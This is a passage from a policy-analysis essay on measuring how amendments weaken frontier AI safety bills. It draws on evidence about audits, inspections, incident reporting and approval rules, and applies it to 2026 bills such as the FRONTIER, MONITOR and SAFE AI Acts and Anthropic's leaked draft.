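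About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. This result is less certain than the one about honesty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits might have changed much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

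Both groups of plants had a legal duty to submit audits. The old rules even limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors. The experiment therefore compares a strong audit clause with a weak one, which makes it evidence about r, the fraction of a weakened provision's effect that survives. If the old audits reduced pollution by x standard deviations compared with no audits at all, then

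r = x / (x + 0.21)

If x is zero, r is zero. If x is 0.05, r is 19%, and r reaches 50% only if the old audits did as much good as the reforms added. Nobody measured x, but a value near zero is plausible because the regulator considered the old audits useless for enforcement.

Suppose an audit clause carries 25% of an AI bill's weight, and an amendment lets developers, rather than the regulator, choose and pay the auditor. If r, the share of the clause's value that remains, is between zero and 20%, the bill loses 20 to 25% of its value, although it still has 100% of its clauses. The rules on auditor independence in a law such as Illinois's could therefore matter more than the audit duty itself. The same concern applies to the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors.

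The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without checks, for instance, would mostly have given auditors more money for the same false reports. So an amendment that deleted only one of the four could remove anything from a small part of the effect to most of it.

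### What an inspection adds

Government inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for their income. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces, chosen at random by the state for safety inspections, with 409 similar workplaces. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no sign that employers lost sales or cut jobs. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 2 to 18% for injuries and 8 to 51% for costs.

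Despite its title, the study was not quite a randomised experiment, because the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw and had to find a comparison group themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate.

The same researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of the country's more dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or 4% at the workplaces that inspectors visited. The result fell just short of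 statistical significance (p = 0.07). It is also conservative, because within the next three years inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that were not chosen. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that an inspection in the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

The effect of 4 to 9% is the benefit of one more visit. All the workplaces had to follow the same safety rules, so the studies don't measure the swing of the rules themselves. They probably understate the swing of a power to inspect, because even employers that inspectors didn't visit knew they could be inspected, and without the power they wouldn't have that worry. The Gujarat experiment gives some tentative support for this, since auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants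 under the old system, where nobody had told them to expect checks.

The size of the swing also depends on how the analyst measures harm. In California, an inspection power would have nearly three times the swing if the analyst measured the cost of injuries instead of their number. Cost is more relevant to the frontier AI laws, since they define a catastrophe by its scale.

### More reports or fewer accidents

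The evidence for incident reporting is weaker. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, gives the usual argument that many near misses usually come before a major accident and share its causes. An organisation that studies its near misses can therefore remove a danger before anyone is hurt.

Aviation is the standard model for incident reporting. After a crash in 1974, US accident investigators recommended a national reporting system, and NASA created one that is voluntary and confidential. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records that reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000. The Federal Aviation Administration has since added other schemes, including one in which safety problems lead to corrective action instead of punishment, according to its *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. A scheme for air traffic controllers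 has produced far more reports than before, and the Flight Safety Foundation says they are also more candid.

Some of these reports have led to repairs. NASA cites an alert about an oscillating wing that contributed to action by the FAA. But a rise in reports can't show that they reduced accidents. The FAA considers voluntary reports very effective for identifying hazards but cautions against using them to measure trends, since many incidents go unreported.

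A hazard can be well documented and still go uncorrected. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Near misses had preceded the crash, as the theory predicts. Michigan Public (2025) reported that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other there 15,214 times in the 39 months to December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. According to FlightGlobal, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, said the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time, and had also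 failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic staff.

The evidence from hospitals is more systematic. In *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that patients were safer as a result. Reporting may have no effect on safety, or the studies may have been unable to detect one.

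Many harmful events never enter the reporting system. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals about 266 cases of harm among a sample of patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals had not recorded 49% of the cases, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The inspector general's own report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. Hospitals investigated few of the cases they did record, and made improvements after even fewer.

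Legal duties to report added little. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at 94 cases that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five. The authorities therefore learned of about 2% of the original 266 cases through mandatory reporting. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reporting duty's weight could depend at least as much on how a reportable incident is defined, and on whether anyone checks for missing reports, as on the duty's deadline.

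Better recording doesn't seem to have made hospitals much safer either. In 2012, an earlier report by the inspector general found that hospitals had missed 86% of harmful events, as TechTarget notes, so recording has improved a great deal. Yet according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital fell only from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018. This comparison is rough because patients and treatments also changed, but it is a reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of risk reduction.

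More reports can make learning harder if nobody has time to study them. Stavropoulou and colleagues note that England's national system received 612,414 reports in six months, of which about 1% involved severe harm or death. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports included written advice on preventing a recurrence. A reporting clause that also funds analysts and requires a response could reduce risk much more than one that only sets a deadline.

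### Approval before sale

A duty to obtain approval can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone. The best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children after other countries allowed its sale in the late 1950s. In the United States, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug did not go on general sale. We cannot tell from this one case how often approval requirements prevent such disasters.

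Approval also delays useful products. If a drug saves lives, the deaths it would have prevented during the wait for approval are a harm caused by the rule. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, but they belong in the swing, unlike a company's lost sales.

In an example with invented numbers, an approval rule for AI models prevents ten units of harm a year by blocking dangerous models. It also delays ten safe models, each of which would prevent two units of harm a year, perhaps by finding software flaws before criminals do. A three-month review loses 10 × 2 × 0.25 = 5 units, so the rule's swing is 10 − 5 = 5. A nine-month review loses 15 units, so the swing is −5. An amendment that changed only the length of the review could therefore make the rule increase harm overall.

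Approval also misses dangers that lie outside the product. Homendy (2026) testified to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that both aircraft in the Washington collision were properly certified. The main danger was a helicopter route that ran beneath the airliners' approach path. An AI model could likewise pass a review and become dangerous later, when a customer connects it to other software or gives it more freedom to act.

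An approval standard for safety equipment may do almost nothing to reduce risk unless another rule requires people to install the equipment. Homendy describes an FAA standard for radio equipment that stops simultaneous transmissions from blocking each other. Only one manufacturer had obtained approval under it since 1994.

### Which findings apply to AI

The finding about who picks and pays the auditor should apply to AI, although the 80% figure may not. The conflict of interest could be worse with so few companies. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 plants a year, so a full team that lost one client would lose about 7% of its work, while an AI auditor with three equal clients would lose a third. Duflo and colleagues note that concern for their reputation may restrain auditors more in a concentrated market, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.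 Random assignment makes less sense when there are only a few qualified auditors and each needs months to understand a developer's systems. A regulator could still choose the auditor and set the fee, so that the developer could not reward a favourable report.

Checking the auditors would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, usually within a couple of weeks of each other. AI has no settled measure of safety, and two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A bonus for agreement might then encourage auditors to copy each other. A second team could still check whether the developer ran the tests it described and whether the auditor reported all the results. It could also repeat some tests if the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model.

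The inspection figures apply less well to AI. OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. An AI regulator could visit every large developer each year, so it would gain little from choosing between companies, but it would still have to decide which models and claims to examine.

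The benefits of an inspection may also fade faster in AI. A guard fitted to a factory machine can protect workers for as long as the machine runs, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. If an inspection's benefit stayed constant for five years in a factory but halved every year at an AI company, the AI company's total benefit over the same five years would be about 39% of the factory's. Corrections to a company's procedures should last longer than corrections to a single model. Slow analysis would also be a problem. The inspector general's 2025 report on hospitals covered harm from October 2018, and if a study of AI incidents took that long, the models involved would be long out of use when it appeared.

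Percentages measured on common accidents are the least safe to apply to AI laws, because most of the harm those laws target would come from rare catastrophes. Suppose an inspection power reduces ordinary AI incidents by 9% but has no effect on catastrophes, which account for 95% of expected harm. Total expected harm then falls by only 0.45%. The power could also work better against catastrophes than against small incidents. In Gujarat, for example, the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts in pollution, but they were responding to penalties they had seen the regulator impose.

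Incident reporting also works less well against rare harms. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite estimates that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. That may be true of some AI misuse, such as phishing, where criminals make many attempts and most fail. But a new model might be the first that can help someone build a particular weapon, and its first serious misuse could be a catastrophe, with no earlier near misses to report. An analyst should therefore give a reporting duty more weight against harms that build up through repeated attempts. Even for those harms, the experience of hospitals and the FAA suggests the weight should be small unless the law also makes someone responsible for acting on the reports.

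## Provisions that work only together

A hospital that records an injury but never investigates it gains little from the record. Reporting duties and duties to act on reports are complements, meaning they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Removing one makes the other less valuable, the opposite of what happens with substitutes. The value of a provision depends on what else is in the law, so it has no fixed weight.

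### A duty, its enforcement and an audit

An invented law contains a duty to fix dangerous flaws before releasing a model (D), enforcement of that duty through investigations and fines (E), and an outside audit (A). An analyst estimates how many units of harm each version of the law would prevent:

| Provisions in the law | Harm prevented (units) |
|---|---|
| D | 2 |
| E | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| D and E | 6 |
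| D and A | 4 |
| E and A | 1 |
| D, E and A | 10 |

The duty is worth 2 alone because some companies obey a law that nobody enforces. Enforcement alone is worth nothing, since there is no rule to enforce. The audit alone is worth 1, perhaps because companies fix a few of the flaws it finds.

No fixed set of weights fits this table. Weights of 2, 0 and 1 fit the laws with one provision, but they make the full law worth 3 units instead of 10. The other 7 units come from combinations. If each letter stands for 1 when the provision is present and 0 when it is absent, the value of any version is

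V = 2D + A + 4DE + DA + 2DEA

The duty and enforcement together prevent 4 units that neither would prevent alone. The duty and the audit together prevent 1 more, and preventing another 2 requires all three provisions.

Enforcement therefore has at least three possible values. Its value alone is 0. Its deletion loss is 6, because the full law prevents 10 units and the law without enforcement prevents 4. Its Shapley value, which takes its name from the economist Lloyd Shapley, is 2.67. To find it, imagine that the legislature adds the provisions one at a time, and average what enforcement adds over every possible order:

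| Order of adding | What enforcement adds |
|---|---|
| E, D, A | 0 |
| E, A, D | 0 |
| A, E, D | 0 |
| D, E, A | 4 |
| D, A, E | 6 |
| A, D, E | 6 |
| Average | 2.67 |

A shortcut is to split each combination's value equally among its members. Enforcement gets half of the 4 units it shares with the duty and a third of the 2 units that need all three provisions, for a total of 2.67. The same method gives the duty 5.17 and the audit 2.17, and the three values add up to 10 before rounding.

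### Deleting two provisions at once

Suppose the legislature deletes both enforcement and the audit. Only the duty remains, and it prevents 2 of the original 10 units, so the law keeps 20% of its value. The other methods give very different answers:

| Method | Share of the law's value retained |
|---|---|
| Value of the remaining text | 20% |
| Clause count | 33% |
| Deletion losses, scaled to add up to 100% | 47% |
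| Shapley weights | 52% |
| Subtracting the separate deletion losses | 0% |

Deleting enforcement alone loses 6 units, and deleting the audit alone loses 4. Subtracting both losses leaves nothing, because the 2 units that need all three provisions are subtracted twice. Shapley weights instead overstate what remains, because they give the duty a share of the reduction it can achieve only alongside enforcement and the audit. Of the four shortcuts, the clause count comes closest here by luck.

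Dilution should instead be measured by the joint deletion loss, which is what the law loses when all the changes happen together. In the example it is 10 − 2 = 8 units, or 80%. In terms of expected harm, H,

dilution = [H(final text) − H(full text)] / [H(no law) − H(full text)]

This formula works for substitutes as well as complements, and for weakened provisions as well as deleted ones. The joint deletion loss also requires only three estimates, one each for no law, the full text and the final text, while exact Shapley values for ten provisions can require 1,024, one for each version of the law.

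The joint loss doesn't show which deletion did the most damage, but the analyst can find out by restoring each provision to the weakened law separately. Restoring enforcement raises the law's value from 2 to 6, and restoring the audit raises it from 2 to 4. An advocate who can win only one amendment should therefore ask for enforcement.

Shapley values are still useful for dividing credit among the provisions of a law that passes intact, because they add up to the law's total effect. They can also help early in a negotiation, when nobody knows which provisions will survive. But they average over every order in which the provisions could be added, and implausible orders count as much as plausible ones. No legislature would enact fines before the duty they enforce. If the analyst drops the three orders in which enforcement comes before the duty, enforcement's average contribution rises from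 2.67 to 5.33, close to its deletion loss.

### What a duty is worth without enforcement

Enforcement is probably the most important complement in an AI law, because so many of the other provisions depend on it. A company that cares only about money will obey a duty if complying costs less than the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × fine

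If any of the three is zero, so is the expected penalty.

Suppose a company could save $20 million a year by skipping safety tests that the law requires. A single $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53, would not deter it even if punishment were certain. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would allow larger fines. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), most breaches would cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long breach could cost $365 million, so a 5.5% chance of punishment would be enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable. If the chance were 1%, the expected fine would be only $3.65 million, and the company would still save money by skipping the tests.

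Larger fines work only if someone can detect a breach. The original FRONTIER Act required large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit and send the results to the federal Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An earlier discussion draft may have been stronger here. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document in which Trahan's office promised that the draft would create whistleblower protection standards.

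Losing a whistleblower channel could matter a lot even if it would rarely be used. Suppose audits give a 4% chance of punishment, and whistleblowers independently give a 3% chance. Together they give a 6.9% chance, which is above the 5.5% needed to make the company run its tests. With only one of the channels, the company is better off breaking the law. The channels are therefore complements in deterring breaches here, even though they are partial substitutes in catching them.

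A regulator or prosecutor must also be willing to act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that the discussion draft let state attorneys general share enforcement so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The July bill kept this arrangement. Deleting it would make little difference if the federal Attorney General enforced the law actively, but could remove most of the deterrent under one who had no interest in AI cases.

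Even a willing investigator needs a way to tell whether a company has broken the law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that OpenAI's proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and a profession of certified assessors that do not yet exist. Until they do, a regulator can prove that a company failed to publish a document, but may struggle to prove that it released a model that was too risky. A ban on releasing such models could therefore prevent less harm than a duty to publish, even though it would prevent more if it could be enforced.

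### Whether disclosure works without penalties

Disclosure duties may need enforcement less than other duties do. A company that publishes its safety practices opens itself to press criticism, questions from customers and lawsuits from people it harms. In a statement on Capitol Releases, one supporter of the FRONTIER Act praised it for building "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" that would inform Congress, courts and the public. If this argument is right, deleting the penalties from a disclosure law would give up much less risk reduction than deleting them from a law that required safety tests.

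Anthropic recently provided a small test of the argument about reputation when it agreed to revise an AI bill without a regulator having to threaten a fine. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked it, and within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

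But this was an easy case for public pressure. Anyone could read the bill and check whether the critics were right, and a company can easily rewrite a draft. It is harder for the public to check whether a developer ran the tests it describes. Public pressure also had more effect on some provisions than on others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino promised to change the wording on state laws, but he defended the draft's aim on the government's power to block models and offered further discussion.

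Public pressure has not been enough to make companies document a proper response to most of the significant risks in the Belfer Center's study of outside evaluations.

Customers care directly whether a model is reliable and keeps their data safe. They have less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack, because most of the victims would be strangers. Courts can help those strangers, and a false safety statement could be useful evidence in a lawsuit. But a lawsuit is a form of enforcement. It also usually comes after the harm, and damages from a large enough catastrophe could exceed what the company can pay.

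The argument works better for the duty to publish a safety framework than for the duty to follow it. Suppose that, in a world of perfect compliance, publication would prevent 3 units of harm and following the frameworks another 7. Without enforcement, 90% of developers publish a framework, because its absence would be embarrassing, but only 30% follow it closely. With enforcement, all of them publish and 80% follow. The law then prevents 4.8 units without enforcement and 8.6 with it:

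0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.8

1.0 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6

In this example, the disclosure law keeps 56% of its value when it loses enforcement, a much larger share than the duty in the three-provision law keeps. Almost all of the loss, 3.5 of 3.8 units, comes from companies that publish a framework and don't follow it. Concern for reputation can replace much of the regulator's enforcement only where outsiders can see the breach.

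Anthropic's arguments for disclosure rules have relied on penalties as well as reputation. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said that companies would have to be publicly accountable for their commitments "or face monetary penalties". Quartz (2026) reported that the company went further in June 2026 and called for binding rules that "go beyond transparency".

### Anthropic's leaked draft

The bill that Politico published shows how a provision can stay in a bill while the provisions it depends on become weaker. Like the original FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft required third-party evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. A count of clauses would therefore list independent evaluation in both texts.

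The evaluators would have been quite different. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that they could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a developer could still drop a strict evaluator the next year, as the plants in Gujarat could.

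The FRONTIER Act also let private organisations do the work, but required them to hold a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Fathom, which advocates this kind of independent verification, notes that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved poor. The risk of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason not to be too lenient.

The two texts differed just as much on what would happen after an evaluator found a danger. Both gave the evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

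Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal court to block the model and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator said. The court would not have to defer to either. It would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode observed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

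Some invented numbers show how these changes combine. The table covers only dangers that a developer would not fix voluntarily.

| Step | Licensed evaluator, order from the Secretary | Self-certified evaluator, order from a court |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds the danger | 70% | 40% |
| Evaluator reports it | 90% | 70% |
| Government or court stops the model in time | 80% | 50% |
| All three happen | 50% | 14% |

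On these numbers, the weaker design stops 14% of such dangers instead of 50%, just over a quarter of the original effect. Restoring the licensed evaluator alone would raise the figure to about 32%, a gain of 17.5 percentage points, and restoring the Secretary's order alone would raise it to about 22%, a gain of 8.4 points. Restoring both would gain 36.4 points, compared with 25.9 for the two separate gains added together, so good evaluation and a quick power to act each reduce more risk when the other is in place.

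Cimino defended the role of the courts by arguing that a power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. A government that blocked safe models for political reasons would also cause harm, and that harm belongs in the calculation. Mowshowitz accepts the danger of abuse but thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He also notes that the evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

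Involving the courts doesn't have to make a block slow. Cimino compared the proposal with emergency powers over workplace safety, and Mowshowitz notes that a court can grant a temporary order there without first notifying the employer. A similar rule for AI could preserve most of the protection against abuse and much of the speed. The requirements Hashim describes, a full case from the department and no deference to anyone's expertise, probably affect the swing more than whether a judge or the Secretary signs the order.

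The draft was not weaker in every respect, and Hashim praises its rules on company security and its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. A good security rule could prevent a theft without any evaluator or court order, so the calculation above understates what the draft as a whole would achieve. Comparing the draft fairly with FRONTIER would require estimating the expected harm under each complete text, as measuring dilution does.

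### Who evaluates, who sets standards and who can stop a model

By December 2026 Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two rival bills had appeared. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, while Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they divide the work differently:

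| Text | Who evaluates models | Who sets standards | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Commerce has no power to set any | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| FRONTIER, original | Licensed private organisations, for the very largest developers | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and evaluators' licences | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
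| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce regulator, through its evaluation rules | The government, whose approval every release needs |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | Secretary of Commerce |

Standards complement both evaluation and the power to stop a model. An evaluator can measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon, but needs a standard to decide whether that is too much. Under the standard in the original FRONTIER Act, a model's expected benefits had to outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the decision to keep detailed technical standards out of the statute, since best practice will change. But companies that can choose their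 evaluator have a reason to pick one who applies such a broad test generously.

Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators would have less reason to please the companies, because the companies would not be paying them. But the design depends heavily on the government having enough skilled staff. If it could fill only half of the posts, the standards and the power to block models would also reduce risk less, because the Secretary would know less about which models failed to meet the standards.

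The MONITOR Act depends less on someone spotting a danger in time, because an approval rule keeps a model off the market until an official acts. An understaffed regulator therefore causes delays, whereas it would block too little under an emergency power, which leaves a model in use until an official acts. A company would also find it hard to hide a breach, because releases are public. But this advantage disappears if the regulator approves models without reading the evaluations closely, and it doesn't extend to models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act would require tests of those as well, and evaluators already working inside the company would be more likely to notice a model that had skipped its test.

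A legislature could weaken any of these bills by changing a single column of the table. If Congress deleted the Secretary's power to block from the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could still find a dangerous model, but the company might face only a fine for releasing it. If Congress instead replaced the government's evaluators with self-certified ones, the Secretary would keep the power to block but have much less reliable information about when to use it. Counting deleted clauses would give one in the first case and possibly zero in the second.

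### Overriding state laws

A federal AI bill's effect also depends on whether it preempts, or overrides, state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Its targets included SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft covered similar ground and would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

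Preemption does more damage in a weak bill than in a strong one. Suppose existing state laws prevent 4 units of harm, and Congress is considering either a strong federal law or a weak one:

| Federal law | Harm prevented if state laws remain | Harm prevented with preemption | Cost of preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Weak | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The same preemption clause sacrifices three times as much risk reduction in the weak bill as in the strong one. Even with preemption, the strong bill improves on the 4 units that the states achieve alone, but the weak bill is worse than passing nothing. A legislature that agreed to preempt state laws and then removed the federal penalties could turn the strong bill into the weak one without changing the preemption clause.

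Anthropic's stated position is consistent with this reasoning. Cimino said that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the company would revise its draft to give the states a clearer role. Mowshowitz objects that the draft did not contain such a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if preemption takes effect before the federal evaluation methods and assessors exist, there may be a period when neither set of rules works.

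The three newer bills avoid this trade because none overrides stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Because the revised FRONTIER Act leaves states free to keep stronger rules or write new ones, it is hard to rank against the original. Its lack of binding federal safety standards is a weakness, but if states use that freedom, the revised bill could leave less expected harm than the original even if its own federal duties achieve less.

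## Thresholds, definitions and start dates

A legislature can also weaken an AI law by changing a number in a definition or delaying the start date, even if it leaves every duty as written. Such a change can reduce the law's protection against risk more than deleting a clause would, because it can make every duty less effective at once.

### How coverage multiplies the value of every duty

For a law judged over a fixed period,

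harm prevented = H × c × t × e

H is the expected harm without the law, and coverage, c, is the share of H that the law reaches. The share of the covered harm that would occur after the law starts is t, and the duties prevent a fraction e of that harm.

In an invented example, expected harm is 100 units over 36 months, and the duties prevent 20% of the harm they apply to. The first draft covers 90% of the harm and starts immediately, so it prevents 100 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 units. An amendment then raises a threshold, which cuts coverage to 60%. The law now prevents 12 units, or 67% of the draft's total. A second amendment delays the start by 18 months. If the risk is constant, half of the covered harm occurs before the law starts, so the law prevents 6 units, or 33% of the draft's total.

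The clause count stays at 100% throughout. Deleting the three most heavily weighted provisions from the ten-provision bill used earlier to compare the two measures would lose 65% of the law's value, slightly less than these two amendments do.

The multiplication assumes that the duties would have worked equally well on the harm that the law no longer covers. Exempting small developers weakens the law less if they would have complied badly, and more if criminals switch to the exempt models. If switching allows a quarter of the harm that the narrower law would otherwise have prevented, that law prevents 9 units instead of 12, even without the delay.

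### Compute, cost and revenue

Most of these laws define whom they cover by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), the cost of that compute, or the developer's revenue. The three states use the same thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combined compute with revenue and spending.

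| Text | Training compute (operations) | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | More than 10²⁵ | No test |
| California's SB 1047, final 2024 text | More than 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million |
| California, New York and Illinois laws, for most duties | More than 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Original FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
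| Original FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Outsiders often have to estimate which models qualify, because some developers publish too little information. To find models above 10²⁵, Epoch AI looked for those that scored at least as well on benchmarks as models known to have passed that level, then estimated the training compute of each.

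The number of models above a threshold is a poor measure of how much risk a law covers. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could cover many more models but little more of the expected harm, if most of the danger comes from the few most capable models.

Compute is a convenient test because a company can calculate it before training begins. But it misses distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones and can acquire much of their ability with far less training. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A distilled model below the threshold can therefore be exempt from the duties on frontier models even if one of the largest developers built it.

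Better training methods also weaken a compute test. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations. The FRONTIER Act partly addressed this by also counting the compute used for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It did not count computation at run time, although a model can become more capable without further training by reasoning for longer or running as many copies working together.

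If such gains meant that models below the threshold accounted for 30% of expected harm instead of 10%, coverage would fall from 90% to 70%, and the law would lose 22% of its value without any amendment.

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to exceed a fixed compute threshold each year. The investor David Sacks raised this objection to Anthropic's leaked draft bill, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The draft set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed cost threshold has the opposite effect, because a developer can train a larger model each year for the same money and remain exempt.

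A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no product could train one of the world's most capable models and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. In the three states, it would face only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer.

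An earlier draft of the federal bill also used a $500 million revenue test, as Roll Call reported in June. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would have covered some companies that the $500 million test misses. A developer with $300 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would have counted as large under the bill but not under the state laws. However, the bill required a company to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that had earned less than $50 million in three years would not have counted as large no matter how much it spent. Requiring a company to meet either test would have removed this gap.

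The bill allowed the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the thresholds but not lower them. If models below 10²⁶ operations proved dangerous, Congress would have had to pass another law to cover them.

### SB 1047's "covered model"

SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to value a change in a threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, before California wrote SB 53. The bill's 5 June 2024 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), contains both the old and new definitions of a "covered model", the kind of model the bill applied to.

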